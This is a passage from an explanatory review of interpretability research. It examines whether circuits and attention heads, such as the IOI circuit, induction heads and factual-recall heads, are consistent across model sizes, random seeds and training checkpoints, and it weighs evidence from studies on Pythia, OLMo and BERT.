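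So the heads in the larger model look more like general disambiguation heads, while those in the smaller model matter more to its performance. Pythia-410M may depend less on these heads because it has 16 times as many heads, and others may fill in. It's unclear whether to say that the two models have "the same" disambiguation heads. In the original sentences, the heads attend to roughly the same places in both models, but they differ in how general they are and how much the model depends on them.

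Rivière and Trott also repeated their analysis of head development for the other seeds of Pythia-14M, and they mention that heads specialized in different patterns across seeds. Their main analyses used a single run of each size, so the causal evidence is mostly about those runs.

### Circuits that look different but do the same work

A mismatch between two circuits doesn't show that the mechanisms differ either. Using a copying task, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that a circuit search can return quite different circuits from the same model. Each prompt in the task consists of five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word.

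They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the Pile, with a mixed sample as a fifth condition, and searched for a circuit three times per condition with fresh words each time. In five Pythia models from 70M to 1.4B this gave

5 models × 5 conditions × 3 searches = 75 circuits.

The study tests whether a difference between circuits is good evidence for a difference in mechanism, which anyone comparing models needs to know. It compares only circuits from the same model, so it doesn't test whether different models share a mechanism.

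The search method, ACDC, starts from all the connections in the model and cuts those whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, but two circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different means.

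#### The transfer test

To see whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested connections on conditions other than the one in which they had found them. They began with the connections that appeared in all five conditions. They then added those that appeared only in, say, the rare-word condition, and measured how much accuracy improved on rare words and on everything else. This gives

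transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the original condition.

The ratio of the accuracy gain on other conditions to the gain on the connections' own condition would be close to 0 if the added connections were specialized for rare words, and 1 if they helped with all words equally. The ratio ranged from 0.81 in Pythia-70M to 0.97 in Pythia-1.4B. In the 1.4B model, the supposedly specialized connections raised accuracy by 0.76 on their own condition and by 0.73 on the others, while an equal number of random connections raised it by only 0.01.

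The connections common to all five conditions alone kept between 14% (in the 1.4B model) and 71% (in the 70M model) of the full circuit's accuracy. Connections that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four models above 70M. Pythia-70M is a special case because it was bad at the task to begin with.

The likely reason is redundancy. If either of two routes is enough to copy the word, ACDC can remove one but must then keep the other, and which one it removes can depend on small differences in the prompts. Keeping only the connections that appear in every condition therefore discards routes that the model uses.

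In a further test that didn't rely on the extracted circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into a run on a prompt from another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

#### Could the test have found a difference?

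A test that never detects a difference would have given much the same results, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with a known difference. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads above the first layer damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse.

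In these six models, two circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The test can therefore detect a clear separation. A pretrained model is less likely to divide two mechanisms so neatly between heads and MLPs, and this control doesn't establish whether the test would detect a subtler difference there.

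Some results on the copying task also complicate the main finding. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower frequency bands reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits from the two higher bands reached only 72% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits are somewhat larger, which may fully explain the difference. The original condition also had a small accuracy advantage, of 0.016 to 0.029, that was statistically significant in all five models. This advantage disappeared when the researchers set the outputs to zero instead of replacing them with values from another prompt. But zeroing also brought the larger models close to zero accuracy, which would make an advantage hard to detect. When the researchers used average values instead, the advantage was again not significant, but transfer efficiency in the 1.4B model was only 66%.

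Repeating the experiment with subject-verb agreement gave efficiencies of 94% to 99%. I think there is strong evidence that most of the structural differences between these circuits don't affect what they compute, but weaker evidence that there is no specialization at all.

#### What researchers leave running

How good a circuit looks also depends on how strictly researchers isolate it. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected connections carry their normal activations. In source-level evaluation, if one of a component's outgoing connections is selected, they all carry their normal activations, even those the search removed. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use this looser method or a similar one.

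The difference can be very large. For the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy across the five models was between 0.12 and 0.62 at the edge level and between 0.51 and 0.99 at the source level. The inflation was 0.22 in Pythia-70M and 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B. This is a problem for comparisons between models because two incomplete circuits can both appear faithful. It is worse for comparisons across size, since the larger model's circuit may get more of a boost than the smaller one's. (Pooling models of different sizes also produced correlations that often vanished or reversed within each model.)

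### What to compare

Researchers can apply the transfer test directly to two checkpoints of one run by taking the connections found at one checkpoint and testing how well they work at the other. They can't do this across seeds or sizes because a circuit from one model can't simply run inside another.

The nearest equivalent is probably to find the relevant components separately in each model, intervene on them in the same ways, and see whether the same predictions change in the same way. The inputs must be varied enough to tell similar functions apart, as "friendly sort of lamb" did for the two heads in Pythia-14M. Each model also needs control ablations, because removing almost any head from a small model may do some damage. If the effects agree under these conditions, there is a good case that the models share a mechanism, even if it sits in different layers or involves a different number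 of heads.

Matching attention patterns are useful for finding candidates, but without a causal test they are fairly weak evidence that two models share a mechanism. Matching onset times in training are even weaker evidence, particularly around step 1,000 in Pythia, when many things change at once.

Evidence that two mechanisms differ should meet a similar standard. Researchers should repeat the circuit search several times in each model before interpreting a low overlap between the two models' circuits. If circuits from a single model overlap by only 0.39, an equally low overlap between models is very weak evidence of a difference. The evidence is much stronger if an intervention that breaks the behavior in one model leaves it intact in the other, provided that backup components aren't hiding the effect.

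## What did the Pythia circuit study find across sizes and checkpoints?

Tigges and colleagues followed the circuits for four tasks through training in Pythia models of several sizes. For one task, IOI, they also intervened on the corresponding heads in each model and compared the effects, which is close to the test needed to support a claim that models share a mechanism. They concluded that the heads in a circuit can change while its algorithm stays the same, and that models of very different sizes tend to use similar algorithms.

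### Four tasks that small models can do

Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that are easy enough for small models and that earlier researchers had studied in other models. Each normal input has a corrupted counterpart that should push the model toward a different answer.

| Task | Example | Right answer | Corrupted version | Score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | Mary gives the drink | Logit difference | 70 |
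| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | "Mary" replaces "Paul" | Logit difference | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 to 99 | The war starts in 1701 | Probability difference | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | "The key on the cabinet" | Probability difference | 200 |

In the last two tasks, several answers can be right, so the score is the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones.

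The researchers first tested the behavior of seven Pythia models, from 70M to 12B parameters, excluding the irregular 1B model. All but the 70M model reached about the same performance by the end of training, and once a model had started to learn a task, it rarely got much worse at it. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn any faster. On IOI, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned about as slowly as the 160M model. Pythia's accuracy on four harder multiple-choice tests showed a similar ceiling.

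The largest models' slower learning surprised Tigges and colleagues, since earlier work had found that larger models learn some tasks faster. Pythia's training settings may partly explain the slower learning. The peak learning rate of the 410M model is 2.5 times that of the 12B model, so model size isn't necessarily the cause.

### Finding a circuit at every checkpoint

They then searched for circuits in five model sizes, from 70M to 2.8B parameters. The most direct method is to corrupt one connection at a time and measure the damage, but this takes too long for large models with 154 checkpoints each. Bayat Makou and colleagues count 1,324 connections in Pythia-70M and 80,581 in Pythia-1.4B.

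Tigges and colleagues instead used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the effects of all the connections together. The basic estimate for one connection is

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − normal activation) × gradient,

where the gradient is the rate at which the task score changes as the activation begins to change. If corruption would raise an activation by 2 and the gradient is −0.3, the estimated effect on the score is −0.6. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for every connection.

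This estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the normal activation and the corrupted one, which is often wrong. For example, a head that gives nearly all its attention to one token may hardly react to a small change but react strongly to a large one. The integrated-gradients version reduces the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the normal and corrupted inputs.

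The researchers then ranked the connections by estimated effect size and looked for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried corrupted activations. They used a binary search over set sizes from one connection to 5% of the total.

EAP-IG is fast, but its rankings can be poor. On their copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of models larger than 160M parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79% to 99%. The 80% requirement should rule out circuits this bad, but a poor ranking can still add connections the model doesn't need. The conclusions about the IOI algorithm are less vulnerable to this problem because Tigges and colleagues also tested the effects of individual heads.

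### The IOI circuit in Pythia-160M

In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Tigges and colleagues list the heads that perform IOI in Pythia-160M at the end of training. In the table below, "4.6" means head 6 in layer 4, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

| Step | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name | Induction heads 4.6, 4.11 and 5.0, with previous-token head 2.6 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first "John" |
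| Steer attention away from it | S-inhibition heads 6.6, 7.2 and 7.9 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and pass on what the first group wrote there |
| Favor the other name | Name-mover heads 8.2, 8.10, 9.4 and 10.7 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Favor the other name | Copy-suppression head 8.9 | Attend to "John" and lower its score |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name-mover heads so that the name-movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name occurred twice and one about where it first occurred. The position signal had the larger effect, and together the two signals accounted for all of the name-movers' preference for the right name.

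One difference between the circuits in Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small is that GPT-2 small's has duplicate-token heads, which attend directly from the second "John" to the first, as well as induction heads. Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, although the larger Pythia models do have them. Pythia-160M's induction heads can detect the repeated name without them, because they attend to the word after the first "John".

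The second difference concerns copy suppression. A copy-suppression head lowers the scores of earlier words that the model is already about to predict. In GPT-2 small, such heads lower the score of "Mary", the correct answer, and so hurt performance. In Pythia, both names already have high scores before the helpful copy-suppression heads act, and these heads mostly lower the score of the name that occurred more often. They don't use the S-inhibition signal, so Pythia has a partly separate route to the right answer.

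Two more heads in Pythia-160M, 9.1 and 9.5, lower the right answer's score. When the researchers ablated the name-movers, these two heads lowered it less, which made up for some of the damage.

### When the heads appear

To see when these mechanisms form, Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in each circuit for four known functions: induction, name-moving, copy suppression and succession. A successor head raises the model's score for the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", which helps with the greater-than task.

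The test for name-movers measures what a head would output if it attended only to a given name. A researcher takes the residual stream at the name's position after the first MLP, applies the head's output weights, and converts the result into token scores. The head's copy score is the share of trials in which the name is among the five highest-scoring tokens.

In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, much as earlier researchers had found in other models. Performance on the greater-than task improved immediately afterward, and successor heads formed at around the same time. Name-movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on IOI. Copy-suppression heads developed over a similar period, but how quickly they formed and how strong they became varied more between models.

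One explanation for the similar timing is that models learn skills in order of how often they help predict text. All Pythia models were trained on the same text, so they would learn frequently useful skills at similar points. Tigges and colleagues consider this consistent with their results, but they didn't test it by varying the frequency of any skill.

Tigges and colleagues are "reasonably sure" that the heads cause the improvements, because the heads also contribute most to performance within the circuits. The timing adds little evidence, since so much else in Pythia changes at around 2 billion tokens. The match is also imperfect later in training, when the combined score for successor heads eventually falls but performance on greater-than does not. They suggest that fewer heads might be contributing to the task, each with a larger effect.

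### Heads that lose their function

In Pythia-160M, the study tracked up to five of the highest-scoring heads for each function. Head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The main successor head, 5.9, lost its function toward the end of training, just as head 11.0 became a stronger successor head. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady.

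Tigges and colleagues mention self-repair, in which some heads compensate when others fail, as a possible reason. But ordinary training might be a sufficient explanation. If one head contributes less and the model's errors increase, the next updates will tend to strengthen other heads that can reduce those errors.

Head 4.6 is a less clear case than it first seems, because the final circuit includes it as an induction head. Induction heads also copy the tokens they attend to, so they can get a high copy score without picking out the right name in an IOI sentence. Head 4.6 may have been an induction head for most of training but stopped copying names. If so, its output changed, but another head didn't necessarily have to take over its role in the IOI circuit.

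### Testing whether the algorithm stays the same

A model could keep its performance by switching to a different algorithm. To rule this out for IOI, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step the known types of head accounted for. They used path patching, which isolates the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen set of later components, the receivers:

1. Run the model on a normal sentence and on an altered one, and save the output of every head.
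2. Run the normal sentence again with the sender's output from the altered sentence. Hold every other head at its normal output, and record what the receivers compute.
3. Run the normal sentence once more, give only the receivers their recorded values, and measure how much the logit difference changes.

They did this for every head that could affect a given step, and calculated

step score = effect of the known heads on the receivers / effect of all heads on the receivers.

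If the S-inhibition heads' effects through the name-movers add up to 1.2 and all heads' effects through the name-movers add up to 2.0, the score for that step is 60%. The other two scores measure how much induction and duplicate-token heads contribute to the input of the S-inhibition heads and how much name-movers and copy-suppression heads contribute to the final output.

They calculated these scores for the 160M, 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B models, leaving out the 70M model because it never learns the task. They tested every checkpoint of the 160M model after its circuit had formed, and about a third of the other models' checkpoints. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% at the final step. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed function.

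This is good evidence that the main steps persist within a training run. If heads of an unknown type had taken over a step, they would have increased the total effect but not the part due to known heads, and the score would have fallen. But a score just above 50% leaves almost half of the effect at that step unexplained, so a second mechanism could be working alongside the known one.

The absolute scores are harder to interpret because the criteria for a "known" head are loose. A head counts as a name-mover if its copy score is above 10%. Wang and colleagues found copy scores above 95% for the three name-movers in GPT-2 small and below 20% for the average head, so a fairly ordinary head might pass. For the first step, a head needs only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, though the researchers then checked each head by inspecting its attention. It's also unclear how they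 treated heads that make the right answer less likely. In the main text, a head counts only if ablating it hurts performance, but in the appendix, negative name-movers count as known heads.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that using the same ones throughout makes checkpoints comparable. That seems right for a single model, but comparisons between sizes are less reliable because the 2.8B model has seven times as many heads as the 160M model, and more of them may pass by chance. A useful baseline would be the step score for the same number of heads chosen by a criterion unrelated to IOI.

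The scores also don't cover the clearest examples of replacement. The score plots begin between 20 and 30 billion tokens, around when head 4.6 stopped acting as a name-mover. Heads 5.9 and 11.0 belong to the greater-than circuit, which has no step scores. The evidence that IOI heads change while the algorithm stays the same therefore comes more from the smaller changes in circuit membership that continue throughout training.

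### Circuit size and membership

Tigges and colleagues measured these changes by calculating each circuit's overlap with those from earlier checkpoints. They used the same ratio as Bayat Makou and colleagues, but counted heads and MLPs instead of connections. They then smoothed the results by giving recent values more weight. Larger models had higher overlap on average and fewer sudden drops, while the 70M and 160M models fluctuated most. On the gendered-pronoun task, circuit membership sometimes changed considerably even late in training. Overlap with the final circuit tended to rise as training went on.

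The greater stability of larger models may partly result from circuit size and learning rate rather than from how the models perform the tasks. Replacing one component lowers the overlap to 0.90 in a circuit of 20, but only to 0.99 in a circuit of 200. Larger Pythia models also have lower learning rates (the peak rate of the 2.8B model is about a sixth of the 70M model's), so their weights probably change less between checkpoints.

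The circuit search itself adds noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that EAP-IG finds a different circuit when researchers draw new examples of the same task or rephrase the prompts. *CIRCUS* describes how the circuit also changes with the pruning threshold, with no principled way to choose between the results. Tigges and colleagues don't report repeated searches with new examples at a single checkpoint, which would show how much turnover to expect when the model hasn't changed. When they gave more weight to important connections, the overlap with the final circuit changed more smoothly, which suggests that much of the turnover involves connections that matter little.

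Circuits also tended to contain more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Only the greater-than correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation above about 0.88 with only five models.

Tigges and colleagues think that larger models spread each role over more heads without necessarily making individual heads more specialized. That is plausible, but the number of available heads may matter more than the number of parameters. On their copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues selected a circuit with 4.3% of the connections in the 410M model but only 2.6% in the 1.4B model, which has the same number of heads. The comparison isn't clean, because the pruning thresholds differed and the 1.4B circuit reproduced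 its model's output less closely.

### How far the consistency extends

The title *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* is broader than the paper's evidence. The paper reports step scores only for the IOI algorithm, and only in four models, the largest of which has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. It reports no circuits for the 6.9B and 12B models. Those models also learn IOI more slowly, which is a reason not to assume that they work in the same way.

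Tigges and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in their title. They write that they used only tasks feasible for small models, and that it is "very possible" that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show different trends. This is probably the most serious limitation. IOI requires picking the name that occurs once, which can be done in only a few simple ways, and a model with induction heads already has most of what it needs. Agreement between sizes on IOI is therefore weak evidence about tasks that only large models can do.

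Tigges and colleagues also note that they studied only Pythia, whose models share an architecture and training setup, so they can't tell whether the results apply to other families such as Qwen. In the workshop version, they add that fine-tuning might change mechanisms in ways that continued pre-training does not, although earlier small-scale studies suggest otherwise.

They studied only one training run per size and don't discuss this limitation. The absence of duplicate-token heads in Pythia-160M could equally be due to its size or its random seed. The additional runs that van der Wal and colleagues later released would help distinguish these explanations. If duplicate-token heads are absent from the IOI circuit in all ten 160M runs and present in all ten 410M runs, size is the likely reason.

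The choice of sentences may also matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced IOI circuits one prompt at a time and found that different sentence templates produced systematically different circuits, including in Pythia-160M. The same name-mover head could receive quite different internal signals while keeping its general role. Averaging over 70 sentences would hide this variation.

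Researchers could also test for the algorithm by looking at the mistakes it should cause. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that rejects repeated names should make more errors when both names occur twice. To test this, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of these cases, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. This test needs no circuit search, so it would take little compute to run on every Pythia model, including the 6.9B and 12B. Similar errors would be only indirect evidence of a shared algorithm, but if repeating both names didn't raise the largest models' error rates, they would probably be doing something that the circuit in Pythia-160M doesn't explain.

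## Do mechanisms last through training?

In Pythia-160M, individual heads lose their function during training while the model's performance stays steady. Researchers can detect this only by comparing checkpoints from different points in training. Checkpoints also show the order in which components appear and whether a component appears before the ability it is supposed to explain.

The order in which a head and an ability appear during training is mainly useful for ruling out explanations. If a model can do a task before a certain head forms, that head can't be how the model first did it, although it may take over later. If the head forms first, it could explain the ability, but so could anything else that changed at the same time.

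Fading is also hard to interpret, because a function can move to another layer. Rivière and Trott found that layer 3 of Pythia-14M got worse at separating word meanings between training steps 5,000 and 50,000. The performance curve was somewhat smoother when they used the best layer at each checkpoint, so other layers may have taken over part of this function.

### Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning

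The best-known study of this kind is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, in which Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they defined as getting better at prediction as the text goes on. Their measure was

in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token.

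In models with more than one layer, the difference between loss near the start of a text and loss late in it was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near its start. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump there. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed none of these changes.

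The models also began to make the mistakes that induction heads should cause. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, they got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" every time until then.

Olsson and colleagues did not treat the timing as proof, because the models might have learned at this point to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. For the large models they had only 15 checkpoints, so a coincidence is less surprising. A constant score after the jump also doesn't show that the same mechanism keeps producing it.

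To go beyond timing, they changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. Each head could mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1,

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. A head can then find the token that followed an earlier "A" without help from a previous-token head in another layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. Barez and colleagues point out that the timing of a circuit's formation helps provide causal evidence that a single checkpoint can't, but doesn't show that the formation caused the ability to develop. The altered architecture tests this stronger claim by intervening on the formation itself. It makes less difference in large models, though, and the new keys could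 also help with computations other than induction.

In small models with only attention heads, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this ablation on their full-scale models. They therefore graded the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational in large models.

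Later studies of small transformers on artificial tasks have mostly supported the finding that induction heads form abruptly, but they show that this depends on more than the amount of training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found that these heads form when the loss suddenly drops. Cutting the direct path from first-layer heads to the output at each checkpoint showed that those heads helped through this path early in training but not toward the end.

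*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained models on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. The models first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from how often each token had appeared in the context, and then switched rapidly to using pairs of tokens. The simpler solution seems to delay the better one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts slow the formation of induction heads. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore applies to Olsson's training setup and could shift in others.

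### Early induction heads are not always the final ones

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tested whether induction heads form once and then stay, as Olsson's account might suggest. It examined about ten checkpoints each of Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

Xu gave the models 2,000 sequences of random tokens. In each, a pair "A B" appeared once and A appeared again later, at which point an induction head should attend to B. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave B at least 50 times the average attention it gave other positions.

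| | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads in the final circuit | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Tokens by which about two-thirds of them had appeared | 6 billion | 10 billion | 41 billion |
| The same as a share of training | 2% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Tokens by which all of them had appeared | 80 billion | 3,048 billion | 1,677 billion |
| Overlap between the first and final circuits | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

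Xu concludes that induction and previous-token heads form within roughly the first 0.3% to 2% of training. These percentages depend heavily on the length of each model's training run. Ten billion tokens is 0.3% of OLMo's run but would be more than 3% of Pythia's. The result also depends on what counts as formed. Even by a looser threshold, OLMo didn't have 30 previous-token heads until 117 billion tokens, or 3.8% of training.

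The dates when induction heads form are also approximate. In Xu's main series of checkpoints, the strongest induction head in Pythia-1B had an attention ratio of 4 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion, with no checkpoints in between. A separate measurement at 2.1 billion tokens found a highest ratio of 125, so at least one head had passed the threshold by then, slightly before Olsson's window. OLMoE's first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already has induction heads, so they could have formed much earlier.

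In OLMo, all the heads in the first circuit stayed in the final one, and the overlap between the two circuits is low only because other heads joined later. In the other two models, strong early heads lost the induction pattern. OLMoE's two strongest heads had ratios above 150 when the circuit formed and 3 or less at the end of training.

#### What became of the heads that dropped out

Three early induction heads in Pythia-1B turned into attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Zeroing them just after they formed reduced accuracy on the random-token task by 10.2 percentage points, but zeroing them at the end of training made no measurable difference.

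One of OLMoE's early heads instead became a duplicate-token head, which attends to the previous occurrence of the current token. Its induction ratio fell from 156 to 1, yet zeroing it at the end of training still lowered the score by 3.1 points. Zeroing another OLMoE head, which had always attended to duplicates and was never an induction head, lowered the score by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Screening the final model only for induction attention would miss both heads.

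Xu takes this to mean that finding the earlier occurrence is one step of induction. In the standard two-head account, a previous-token head supplies the necessary information, so it's unclear exactly what the duplicate-token heads contribute.

The accuracy figures also may not fit Xu's claim that the ability stays stable while the heads change. The finished models got only about 4% to 5% of the random-token predictions right. Removing Pythia's early heads lowered its accuracy by 10.2 points, so its accuracy must have been at least that high when they formed. It apparently fell by half or more afterward. Xu also studied only one run of each model and expects the particular heads that come and go to differ between runs. Pythia-1B's unusual shape is another reason to test a second model from the same family.

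Every head that became an attention sink remained one, so the number of sinks only grew. In Pythia-1B, for instance, it rose from 7 to 63. In OLMo, the share of heads acting as sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens, long after the first induction heads had formed. A model can evidently reorganize much of its attention well after the early period that most studies of induction heads focus on.

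### Turnover in factual recall

Models take longer to learn facts than induction, so the mechanisms for recalling facts have more time to change. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada and the director of *The Godfather*, through the training of OLMo-7B. It used 40 snapshots from 20 to 838 billion tokens, and the final model at 2.7 trillion. Accuracy first reached 80% at 104 billion tokens for facts about places and similar categories, and at 293 billion for facts about people's names.

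For each token of a factual sentence, they traced the prediction backward through the model and kept the connections that contributed more than a set amount. They then sorted the heads by how widely each one contributed. A "general" head helps with tokens throughout the sentences, while an "answer-specific" head helps only with the answers to individual facts. Other heads fall in between, helping with entities or with the answers to one kind of question.

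The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 of the model's 1,024. General heads were by far the most stable, with a 95% chance of keeping their role from one snapshot to the next. Answer-specific heads had a 48% chance of keeping theirs and a 29% chance of becoming inactive. Broadly useful heads probably last longer because almost any training text reinforces them.

Some of the measured turnover may come from how heads are classified. A head counts as active if its average contribution passes a threshold of 0.1, so a head near the threshold can appear to change roles repeatedly even though its contribution barely changes. Hakimi and colleagues say that other reasonable thresholds gave the same overall trends, but we can't tell from this how many individual changes are real.

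They also stress that the answer-specific heads in the final model and in the last snapshot before it had an overlap of only 0.2. That snapshot comes from less than a third of the way through training, so the low overlap could reflect gradual change over the nearly 1.9 trillion tokens that followed.

MLPs looked steadier than heads, but Hakimi and colleagues caution against reading much into this. They used a much higher threshold for MLPs, and each MLP contains many neurons, which could change roles individually while the MLP as a whole still counted as general. The study also traced contributions instead of intervening, because activation patching would have taken too much compute for 40 snapshots of a 7B model. It therefore can't distinguish a head the model needs from one whose loss other heads could compensate for.

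### Suppressing a mechanism while it forms

Researchers can also interfere with training and see what the model then fails to learn. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. Some of BERT's heads attend from a word to its grammatical neighbors, such as from a noun to the adjective that describes it. The researchers call this syntactic attention structure and measured it by how accurately they could reconstruct a sentence's grammar from where the heads attend.

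In three training runs, this attention structure appeared abruptly during a steep drop in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The models then got better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. MultiBERTs followed similar trajectories. This order fits the idea that the attention structure makes the grammatical ability possible, but across runs, models with more of the structure were not better at grammar.

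Chen and colleagues therefore trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

training loss = prediction loss + λ × attention to grammatical neighbors.

A positive λ penalizes the pattern, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs per setting. The models were fine-tuned on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Guessing would score 0.50 on the grammar test.

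| Treatment of syntactic attention | Prediction loss | GLUE score | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammatical abilities, and Biderman and colleagues cite the experiment as confirming the link. "Necessary" seems too strong for the average result, because the penalized models kept about 70% of the normal models' advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues also say that the models eventually find other ways to represent some of these abilities. The penalized models were worse at prediction overall, too, so part of the lost grammar accuracy might come from the penalty making useful nearby words harder to attend to. Still, the experiment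 is better evidence than the order of events alone, because the researchers changed the structure and the ability changed with it.

Unexpectedly, the brief penalty slightly improved prediction and made the structure appear sooner and more strongly once the researchers lifted it. They suggest that the early penalty gives the model time to learn other useful patterns that the syntactic strategy would otherwise crowd out. The advantage was no longer significant in longer runs.

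Suppressing the pattern for much longer could prevent the abrupt rise. Under the penalty, the loss showed an early break at around 6,000 steps, apparently because the model was adopting a different strategy. Models could still develop syntactic attention if the penalty was lifted well before this change, but not if it was lifted afterward. Lifting it in the middle of the change produced the worst models. Whether a mechanism forms can therefore depend on what the model has already learned, which may be one reason different training runs end up with different circuits.

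### Leftovers from early training

Chen and colleagues raise a further problem with studying only finished models. A mechanism might be useful early in training and then become vestigial. If later parts of the model have adjusted to its output, ablating it may still hurt performance, even though the model would have worked just as well had it learned to do without it.

Class-selective neurons in image classifiers are probably the clearest case of a mechanism left over from early training. These neurons respond mainly to one class, such as pictures of dogs, and they once seemed a promising way to understand a network because they are easy to interpret. But, as Biderman and colleagues recount, researchers found that selectivity can harm performance, and Ranadive and colleagues (2023) traced the neurons to an early stage of training.

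Ranadive and colleagues found that class-selective neurons emerged in the first few passes through the data, then receded quickly but not completely. Ablating these neurons did more harm in this early phase than later. Suppressing selectivity hurt the final network if done early in training but had little effect if done later. The neurons were therefore important for learning, but studying those that remain in a finished network reveals little about how it classifies images. Someone who inspected only the final checkpoint could easily have concluded that they were central to classification, because each one matched a class so neatly.

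In the two suppression experiments, briefly preventing syntactic attention at the start of training did not harm BERT, but preventing class selectivity at the start harmed image classifiers. An early mechanism may therefore be a useful step toward later ones or a shortcut that hinders them, and researchers can only find out which by intervening.

### Abilities that appear and then fade

In-context learning can be temporary. Singh and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial data in which a model could label an item either by copying the label from examples in the prompt or by remembering it from training. The models first learned to use the prompt, then gradually switched to memory, even as their training loss kept falling. A study of the final checkpoint would have found little sign that the models had ever used the prompt.

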